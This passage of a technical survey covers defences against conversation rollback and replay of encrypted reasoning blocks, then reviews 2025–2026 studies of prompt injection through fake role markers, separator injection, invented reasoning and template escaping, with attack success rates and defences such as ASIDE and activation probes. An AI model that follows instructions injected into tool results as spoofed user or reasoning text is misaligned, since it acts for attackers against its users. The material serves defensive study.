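The prefix check does stop a client from deleting only step 3, because block 3 came after the withdrawal and would fail the check without it. To undo the withdrawal, the client must also discard Claude's later reasoning, which the client may not want anyway.

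### When going back is legitimate

Most requests that return to an earlier point in a conversation are ordinary use. If the connection fails before the answer arrives, the client can't tell whether the server received the request, so it sends the request again. Users ask for another answer or reword their last question. A developer may try two fixes for test_auth.py from the same starting point, and researchers may send one prompt hundreds of times to see how much the answers vary. A provider that rejected every old version of a conversation would break all of these uses.

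Rollback also gives a developer little they didn't already have, because they could start a new conversation with delete_branch and never withdraw it. The only advantage of the old version is that it includes Claude's genuine earlier reasoning.

Replaying an earlier history matters more when the sender is not the person who set the rules. Some applications keep the conversation in the user's browser. If the developer withdrew the delete_branch tool in such a conversation because the user had lost permission to delete branches, the user could restore a copy from before the withdrawal. The same applies to a spending limit or a withdrawn consent that exists only as a message in the history. The developer can prevent this by checking the user's current permission in the software that runs delete_branch, which works whatever version of the conversation Claude has read.

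A client can return to the same point in a conversation repeatedly until the model agrees to a harmful request. If the model wrongly agrees 1% of the time and the results are independent, 100 attempts produce at least one such answer with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The client could instead start a new conversation for each attempt, but going back is easier when the attack needs a long build-up. The provider could limit repeats by counting them, which also requires state.

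An exact repeat of a request can accidentally cause harm if the provider runs a tool with external effects. For example, the repeat could send the same email twice, even though every check on the history worked.

### Expiry times

The available remedies differ mainly in what the server has to remember.

| Remedy | What the server remembers | How long an old copy works |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry time | Nothing except its key | Until the stated time |
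| Single-use identifier | One identifier per response | Until someone uses it |
| Counter or latest-state hash | One value per conversation | Until the conversation continues |
| Key rotation | The keys still in use | Until the server deletes the old key |
| Revocation list | The items on the list | Until someone adds it to the list |

*JSON Web Token Best Current Practices*, a draft internet standard (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2026), describes JSON Web Tokens as sets of claims that an issuer can sign, encrypt or both. A security handbook page, *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, lists fields for a token's time of issue, its earliest time of use and its expiry time, from which a recipient must reject it. A provider could put the same times inside an encrypted block and compare them with its clock.

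In the delete_branch example, if blocks had a one-hour lifetime and the developer withdrew the tool ten minutes after Claude produced block 2, that block would still work for another 50 minutes. A shorter lifetime would inconvenience users who return after a lunch break.

The server could support long conversations by reissuing old blocks with later expiry times. But it couldn't tell the current version of a conversation from a rolled-back one, so a client could keep the old version valid by having its blocks reissued too.

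### Single-use identifiers

Web tokens can also include an identifier, in a field called "jti". To detect repeats this way, the recipient must store the identifiers it has already accepted.

TLS has the same problem with early data, or 0-RTT. A client that has connected to a server before can include data in its opening message without waiting for a reply. According to Rescorla, this saves a round trip "at the cost of certain security properties". The message doesn't depend on anything new from the server, so someone can record it and send it again.

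The previous edition of the IETF's TLS 1.3 standard listed three defences against replay: single-use tickets, a record of opening messages and freshness checks. Rescorla's list of technical changes in the current edition includes no changes to these defences.

- **Single-use tickets.** The server gives the client a ticket for its next connection and accepts each ticket only once. It can keep a database of valid tickets and delete each one after use.
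- **Recorded opening messages.** The server remembers the opening messages it has recently received and rejects duplicates.
- **Freshness checks.** The server rejects early data from a message that seems too old. It then needs to remember only the messages recent enough to pass, which limits the size of the record.

According to *TLS 1.3 0-RTT and Anti-Replay*, an account of these rules on a personal website, the minimum guarantee is that each server instance accepts the same 0-RTT data at most once. A service with five instances that keep separate records could therefore accept five copies. The account also says that TLS can't prevent duplicates caused by a client's own retries, so applications have to handle them.

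A model provider could issue a separate token with each answer and accept it only once. When the client continued the conversation, the server would mark that token as used and issue another. The reasoning blocks themselves couldn't be single-use, because the client resends each block with every later request.

This would stop exact repeats, rollbacks and second branches, including legitimate ones. If an answer were lost on the way to the client, the server would reject the retry because it had already marked the token as used. The server could avoid this by keeping the answer for a few minutes and resending it, but then it would be storing content as well as an identifier.

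### How much would the server have to store?

As a hypothetical case, take a provider that issues a billion blocks a day, each with its own 16-byte identifier, and remembers every identifier for 30 days:

10⁹ × 30 × 16 bytes = 480 GB

The index and backup copies would add to this, but the total would still be small for a large provider. The blocks would need to expire after 30 days, because the server could no longer recognise repeats of older blocks.

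Speed and coordination would be harder. A billion blocks a day averages about 11,600 new entries per second. The server would have to look up an identifier and mark it as used in a single operation, or two copies arriving at the same moment could both pass. All the machines that accept the blocks would need to share the record. Many of Anthropic's blocks work on its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, so the record would have to cover services run by three companies.

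A Bloom filter, a compact record that sometimes matches a new item as a repeat, would reduce the storage. At an error rate of one in a million, it needs about 29 bits per item, or roughly 108 GB for the same 30 days. But with a billion checks a day, it would wrongly flag about 1,000 new items as repeats daily.

### Counters and latest-state hashes

The server could store less by keeping one value for each conversation. With a counter, it would put a conversation identifier and a turn number in each block and record the highest turn number it had issued for that conversation. In the delete_branch example, it would have recorded turn 3, so a request ending with block 2 would be out of date.

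A hash of the whole latest version of the conversation is more precise than a turn number. If two machines accidentally issued different versions of turn 3, both versions would have the same turn number but different hashes. Let *L* be the stored hash and *h* the hash of the history in the new request, up to the last answer. The server accepts the request only if *h* = *L*, then replaces *L* with a hash that includes the new message and answer.

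If the billion blocks came from 100 million new conversations a day, and the server kept a 16-byte identifier and a 32-byte hash for each conversation, thirty days of records would take up 144 GB. The server would not have to keep any text.

The provider could let the client request a new branch from an earlier point in the conversation and keep a separate record for each branch. But a client that could branch from any point could branch from before a tool was withdrawn. To prevent this, the provider could require every branch to include certain messages, such as the one withdrawing the tool. It would then need records only for conversations that contained such a message.

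A client could still remove every reasoning block and present the visible text as a new conversation. Without a block or token linking the request to the old conversation, the server could not identify which record to check. To prevent rollback completely, a provider would have to require such a token for every continuation, and clients could no longer import or rewrite histories freely.

### Changing and withdrawing keys

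When a provider changes its encryption key, it usually keeps the old one for a while so that existing blocks still work. Once it deletes the old key, every block made with that key stops working. This limits the damage from a leaked key, but it is a very coarse form of expiry, because a current conversation and an abandoned version of it from the same day expire at the same time.

A revocation list is more selective. The server lists the identifiers of compromised conversations or accounts and rejects their blocks. The list can stay short because it contains only exceptions, but somebody has to notice a compromise before it can be listed. Revoking the whole conversation would not solve the delete_branch problem, because blocks 1 and 2 belong to both the current version and the rolled-back one.

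### Two kinds of nonce

Replay protection and encryption both use values called nonces, but for different purposes. In replay protection, a freshness nonce shows that a request is new. The server either chooses the nonce for that request or remembers which nonces it has already accepted.

An encryption nonce only has to differ between encryptions under the same key, because encrypting two different messages with the same key and nonce is unsafe. The server can safely decrypt block 1 with the same nonce every time the client returns it.

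In AES-GCM, a common form of authenticated encryption, encrypting two messages with the same key and nonce exposes their bitwise XOR, *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂. An attacker who knows or can guess part of one message can then recover the same part of the other. Reusing the nonce can also let the attacker forge authentication tags, so the provider could no longer rely on them to show who made a block.

AES-GCM nonces are usually 96 bits long. If a system chooses them at random, NIST, the US standards agency, allows at most 2³² encryptions under one key. At a billion blocks a day, a single key would reach that limit in

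2³² / 10⁹ ≈ 4.3 days

The limit is conservative. The chance that any two nonces had matched would be about 1 in 8.6 billion after 4.3 days and about 1 in 176 million after 30 days. But a match could expose customers' reasoning or allow forgeries, so it makes sense to stay well below the limit.

The provider could change its key every few days or give each account its own key. If a million accounts shared the billion blocks equally, each account's key would take more than 11,000 years to reach the limit. Rescorla notes that the current TLS standard requires a new key before a connection exceeds its usage limit, which the previous edition only recommended. No model provider has published enough about its encryption to show whether this calculation applies.

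Changing keys to stay within the nonce limit doesn't prevent replay. If the server keeps the old key for decryption, it still accepts the old blocks.

### Conversations stored by the provider

The client can't rewrite a conversation that OpenAI stores for it, but storage alone doesn't prevent rollback. The client continues from a stored response by sending that response's identifier, and OpenAI's guide does not say that it must be the latest response. A client that kept the identifier of the answer in step 2 could presumably continue from there, which would leave out the later withdrawal. The server has the information to detect this, but would also need a rule to reject it.

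| | History stored by the provider | History held by the client | History held by the client, latest hash held by the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the client change earlier text? | No | Yes, where no block or tag covers it | Only by starting again as a new conversation |
| Can the server detect rollback? | Yes, if it tracks the latest response | No | Yes |
| What does the provider keep? | The full conversation | Its keys | A short record |
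| Can the conversation move elsewhere? | Only the parts the client has copied or can export | The visible text can | The visible text can |

OpenAI's Zero Data Retention customers can't use stored conversations. Storing a hash per conversation would retain far less data than storing the transcript, but it would still record that a conversation existed, and perhaps when it last changed.

Software that mixes the two approaches can fail. In the forum thread *store: false breaks multi-turn computer-use*, a developer reported turning storage off but returning a reasoning item with only its identifier. The API looked for a stored copy and returned a 404 (not found) error. Another user got the request to work by asking for encrypted reasoning on the first turn and sending it back. A third said that an invented identifier would also work in that case, because the API did not need earlier state to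 recognise it.

A developer who keeps the conversation history can move the visible messages to another company's model, but the encrypted reasoning is unreadable there. If the provider stores the history, switching is harder unless the developer also keeps a copy. If the provider loses or deletes its copy, the developer's is the only one left.

### VCT's signed transcripts

Parties other than the provider may also want to detect an old version. In *VCT*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a server that might show users an outdated or incomplete record. They want conversations to be reliable enough for courts and auditors, and note that lawsuits and a criminal investigation in the United States have already used chat records as evidence.

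VCT stands for Verifiable Conversation Transcript. The server stores the conversations, and each of the user's devices keeps a short signed summary of the latest state it has verified. The system builds this summary in three layers:

1. It hashes each question and answer together with the model settings, attached files, time and previous hash. A branch therefore forms a chain that ends in a single hash.
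2. It combines the final hashes of all the branches in a conversation into one hash, called a Merkle root. It does this by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs until one remains.
3. It combines the roots of all the user's conversations into an account root in the same way.

The user's device and the server each sign the account root and the time. The server can prove that an answer was in the account by supplying the hashes needed to recalculate the root. In a test with 100 conversations, the proof linking one conversation to the account root was 256 bytes.

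VCT treats a return to an earlier point as a normal operation. If a user edits an old question, the system adds a branch and keeps the original. In the delete_branch example, the signed record would contain both the branch with the withdrawal and the later branch without it. An auditor could see from the recorded times that the second branch began after the withdrawal, but VCT would not stop the model from answering on that branch.

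Deletion has stricter rules, because a device must have the server's latest account root before it can delete a conversation, and the other devices must acknowledge the deletion before they can make further changes. The server replaces the conversation's root with a deletion marker that includes the old root, so the signed record shows that the conversation existed. This is similar to requiring every branch to include a tool withdrawal.

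A different check covers a server that sends a device an old but validly signed state. Suppose a laptop's latest confirmed state is from 10:00. The user's phone adds a message at 10:05, and the laptop asks for updates at 10:10, but the server leaves the message out. If the server sends the message later, the laptop will reject the update because the message should have been in the 10:10 response. This check can't detect the omission at 10:10, and it never will if the server never sends the message. The check also depends on accurate clocks, but the researchers tested it with simulated times that always increased.

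To detect messages that the server withholds, the user's devices synchronise with the server, pause all conversations, and then compare their signed roots over an encrypted connection. If the roots differ, VCT reports a fork, meaning that the server has given the devices incompatible versions of the account. The two signed roots are the evidence.

This evidence is weaker than Xing and colleagues claim. Their procedure for an outside auditor accepts any two different roots with valid signatures as evidence of a fork. An honest account's root differs after every change, so yesterday's root and today's would also count. The auditor can't tell from the signatures whether the devices had synchronised before comparing them. A dishonest user could therefore accuse an honest server, which is one of the threats the system is meant to address.

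If the server numbered each account's signed states, two different roots with the same number would prove a fork. A dishonest server could avoid this by giving the two versions different numbers, so the auditor would also need to check the changes that connect one state to the next. VCT's server already keeps a history of these changes, but the auditor's procedure does not include requesting it.

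## Ordinary text that imitates role markers, 2025–2026

A server that stored every conversation and verified every block would still control only what goes into the prompt. The model would have to infer who wrote each part. If a tool returns a file, such as test_auth.py, that contains a fake user marker followed by a request, encoding the marker as ordinary text keeps both inside the tool result, but the model may still treat the request as the user's.

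Edelman and colleagues call this role spoofing. In October 2026, they reported that it worked on every model they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5.

### Earlier evidence from separators

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Separator Injection Attack*, gave four small open models two questions in one prompt and measured which one they answered. The score was

*B* = *F* − *L*

where *F* is the share of prompts in which the model answered the first question and *L* the share in which it answered the last. The average was 0.25 when only a line break separated the questions. When the researchers put an extra user marker between them, it fell to −0.91, so the models nearly always ignored the first question.

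These were the models' own markers, but altered copies also had some effect. One set of attacks, meant to make Llama 3 print a fixed phrase, succeeded 52% of the time without a marker, 84% with a real one, and 61% to 66% with markers altered to get past a filter.

Later in 2025, *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee) added imitated chat templates to fake conversations placed in tool output, and average attack success rose from 13.8% to 45.6%. Some of that gain may have come from tokenizers that turned the typed markers into real reserved tokens.

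### How much correct encoding helps

To separate the two effects, *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave open models identical text with the fake markers encoded differently. In each of the 400 cases, an agent received a tool result containing an instruction to call a harmful tool.

| Model | Markers as reserved tokens | Markers as ordinary text | Roles named in plain words |
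|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

Encoding a marker as ordinary text also makes the prompt longer. As a control, the researchers kept the reserved tokens and split other words to add the same number of tokens. The extra length made almost no difference, so the reserved tokens themselves gave the attack most of its strength on three of the four models.

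Qwen3-8B was the exception, apparently because it inferred from the text during reasoning that a new message had begun. With reasoning turned off, the attack using ordinary-text markers succeeded only 35.8% of the time.

An attacker who knows about the defence can also look for substitutes for the reserved tokens. Zhan and colleagues searched more than 100 alternative spellings per model, and the best came within 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points of the undefended attack. On three models, the best substitute was an ordinary token with an embedding close to the reserved token's. The model can therefore respond in the same way to a similar embedding even when the tokenizer keeps the reserved identifier out of someone's text.

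### The 2026 role-spoofing study

In principle, a model can identify the sender of a message by finding the last real start token and reading the role name after it. Edelman and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can do this, then tested whether commercial models do it in practice.

They let the attacker write anything in a tool result, but the tokenizer encoded all of it as ordinary text. The injected text imitated both the markers and the messages of a continuing conversation, including a new request from the user. Because a model might refuse some requests from anyone, the researchers also had the real user make the same requests. They report the ratio

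*R* = success when injected / success when the user asks

The first three result columns below come from office tasks in AgentDojo, a test environment for agents. The last column comes from the researchers' own testbed of 24 tasks involving bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and climate control.

| Model | User asks | Injected | Ratio | Injected, own testbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% | 100% |
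| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% | 98.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | – | – | – | 98.5% |

The ratio above 100% for Opus 5 is within the margin of error. The rates for real users are low partly because some of AgentDojo's tasks are obviously malicious. In the testbed, the user's and the attacker's tasks came from the same pool, and every model completed more than 95% of tasks correctly without an injection.

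These conditions favoured the attacker. AgentDojo normally converts tool output to YAML, which escapes some characters. With that conversion, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4, at a ratio of 87%, but not on Opus 5. When the researchers switched to JSON and escaped quotation marks and line breaks, the attack worked on both models, at ratios of 83% for GPT-5.4 and 84% for Opus 5. Developers therefore couldn't rely on the output format for protection.

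The rates are much higher than those Zhan and colleagues found for ordinary-text markers on most of their models, but the two studies used different models, tasks and injections. Together, the results suggest that correct encoding makes simple forgeries less effective but doesn't stop a more complete imitation of a conversation.

### Why models fall for it

Edelman and colleagues distinguish between content and structure as cues to a message's source. Content is a cue because short instructions usually come from users and structured data usually comes from tools. Structure means the markers and role names around a message. The correct rule uses structure but counts only real reserved tokens.

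To test the effects of content and markers separately, the researchers asked models whether a passage had come from a tool. In one version, they merged messages from several roles into one, which made the content misleading without adding fake markers. In the other, they put fake markers around random web text. Gemini 3.6 Flash was almost never wrong about misleading content but failed on fake markers, while GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content. The results depended on how the researchers worded the question, so they are only a rough guide to how each model works.

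Training on ordinary conversations doesn't teach a model to distinguish real role markers from fake ones, because those conversations contain no fakes. In a two-layer construction, a version that trusts fake markers and a version that ignores them produce identical output on such conversations, so training on them doesn't favor the version that ignores fakes.

Training a model against one cue can make it rely more on the other. The researchers first trained a very small model on artificial conversations. Misleading content then fooled it, but fake markers alone did not. Further training against misleading content reversed this. They then fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3.5-27B and tested them on kinds of injection excluded from training. The table shows how often each version identified the sender correctly.

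| Test | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on fake markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Other fake markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

### Imitated reasoning and tool results

An attack doesn't need role markers if its text sounds enough like the role it imitates. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* by having another language model write a justification for a harmful request in the target model's reasoning style, then adding it to the user's message. On 313 harmful requests, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against o4-mini and two gpt-oss models, and 17% to 52% of the time against three GPT-5 models. Without the added justification, no model complied more than 4% of the time.

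In another test, an agent had to summarise a web page containing a hidden fake user command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone worked at most 2% of the time on all but one model. Adding invented reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70% on every model.

Absurd reasons, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%). Removing the reasoning style but keeping the argument cut success from 61% to 10%. Hiding the raw reasoning of o4-mini and GPT-5 from customers did not prevent the imitation.

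Zhan and colleagues tested forged tool-result markers. Many models mark tool output with special tokens that their tokenizer configuration does not declare as special. The usual option for splitting typed markers then skips these tokens, so a typed copy becomes the real token. They found this problem in 33 of the 67 distinct configurations among the 400 most downloaded chat models. In the models they tested, an attack using only these markers worked 9.4 to 19.9 percentage points more often with the real tokens than with ordinary text. A developer can fix this in the tokenizer, but that wouldn't help against forged reasoning that relies on style alone.

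### Why web escaping doesn't fit prompts

Many applications build prompts from templates with slots for outside text, such as a document or support ticket. Handlebars, a template language originally designed for web pages, replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML when a slot is in double braces, and inserts the text unchanged when the slot is in triple braces.

Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, checked which role markers survive the replacement:

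| Marker format | Share of marker types that survive |
|---|---|
| ChatML, Llama 3 and XML tags | 0% |
| Llama 2 | 33% |
| Markdown headings | 100% |
| "Human" and "Assistant" labels with colons | 100% |

The first three formats use angle brackets, which HTML escaping replaces because they have a special meaning in HTML. Escaping doesn't change square brackets, colons or hash signs, which prompts also use to mark roles. A browser also follows a fixed grammar in which an escaped bracket can't open a tag, but a language model has no such grammar for ordinary text and may respond to anything that looks enough like a marker.

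Rashidi ran 5,760 trials on four models. When the goal was to make GPT-4o mini abandon its task, escaping reduced the success rate of Llama 3-style markers from 56% to 12%. Colon labels worked every time, with or without escaping. A plain instruction with no markers succeeded 88% of the time without escaping and 90% with it, so an attacker didn't need markers. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every attack, escaped or not. The other three models are old, so the success rates matter less now than which markers still work after escaping.

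Escaping also changes legitimate text. If the coding agent inserted test_auth.py through a double-brace slot, Handlebars would replace every quotation mark and equals sign in the file with an HTML entity.

### Three defences compared

| Defence | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Escaping in the application | Certain characters never reach the model unchanged | Other marker formats, and text that imitates a role by style |
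| Training on fake markers | Nothing certain; it makes the model more resistant to markers like those in training | Misleading content and new kinds of imitation |
| Role information outside the text | Text can't change the role the software assigns to it | The model may still follow instructions in text labelled as data |

Training can have side effects. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned a Mistral model with StruQ's method, it answered almost only the first question when given two legitimate ones, and its score for this behavior rose from 0.01 to 0.90. Qwen3.5-27B still scored perfectly on clean conversations after its fine-tuning, but that test measured only whether it could tell who sent a message, not its other abilities.

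Role information outside the text is the most promising of the three, because it gives the model a signal an attacker can't type. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, add it to the embeddings. If *E*(*x*) is the usual embedding of token *x*, the model receives

*E*(*x*) for an instruction, and *R* · *E*(*x*) for data

where *R* is a fixed rotation that takes each pair of numbers (*u*, *v*) in the embedding to (−*v*, *u*). The same word therefore has a different embedding in a file than in an instruction. The developer's software decides which text counts as data, and ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to use the difference.

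On average across several small models, ASIDE reduced the success rate of injections from 14.7% to 4.9% in one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% in another, taken from StruQ. General usefulness changed little. The comparison models used reserved tokens to separate instructions from data, so ASIDE's rotation helped beyond what those tokens did. ISE, an earlier method that adds a learned offset to the embeddings of data, performed about the same as the reserved tokens alone.

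Like StruQ's models, ASIDE's still followed some instructions in text labelled as data. ASIDE was tested with only two roles and a single exchange, while an agent has to distinguish several roles over a long conversation. Edelman and colleagues note that other papers report better resistance to injection from role embeddings, gaps between messages or separate streams for each role, but that these papers did not test forged special tokens.

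### A verified block beside an imitation

Suppose the server verifies a reasoning block in which Claude concluded that the bug is in the login code. A tool result with the contents of test_auth.py includes invented reasoning, which concludes that the agent should delete the login check. The server correctly records which text is verified reasoning and which is a tool result. If the model still treats the invented reasoning as its own, it may delete the login check even though every integrity check passed.

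Ye and colleagues found evidence of this confusion inside open models. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to estimate how strongly the model represents text as its own reasoning. Invented reasoning in user messages scored 79% on average, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning. None of these studies tested an imitation against a provider's encrypted block, but encryption probably wouldn't help because the model reads the decrypted text.

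Edelman and colleagues use a similar probe as a detector. The server already has the correct role of every message, so it can compare it with the probe's estimate. If the probe classifies part of a tool result as something other than tool output, the server flags that part. The researchers trained the probe on conversations filled with random tokens, so it had to rely on the role markers instead of the content.

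On Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, the probe detected more than 99% of the role-spoofing injections that had fooled the model at least once in eight attempts, with no false alarms. Asking the model who had sent the text also worked, except when the injected text told it to give the wrong answer. In that case, Gemma missed nearly every injection and Qwen missed 75%, while the probe still caught them all.

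The probe doesn't change the model, so it affects ordinary performance only through false alarms and extra computing. The researchers say the extra computing is very low but give no figure. They tested 2,156 clean runs and conversations. If the true false-alarm rate were 1 in 1,000, a sample that size would still have about a 12% chance of producing no false alarms.

The detector requires access to the model's activations, so API customers would depend on their provider to run it. It also can't catch an injection that doesn't imitate another role. The researchers trained it to separate tool output from user and assistant messages, so it isn't designed to find invented reasoning inside a user message, which Ye and colleagues used in their first attack.
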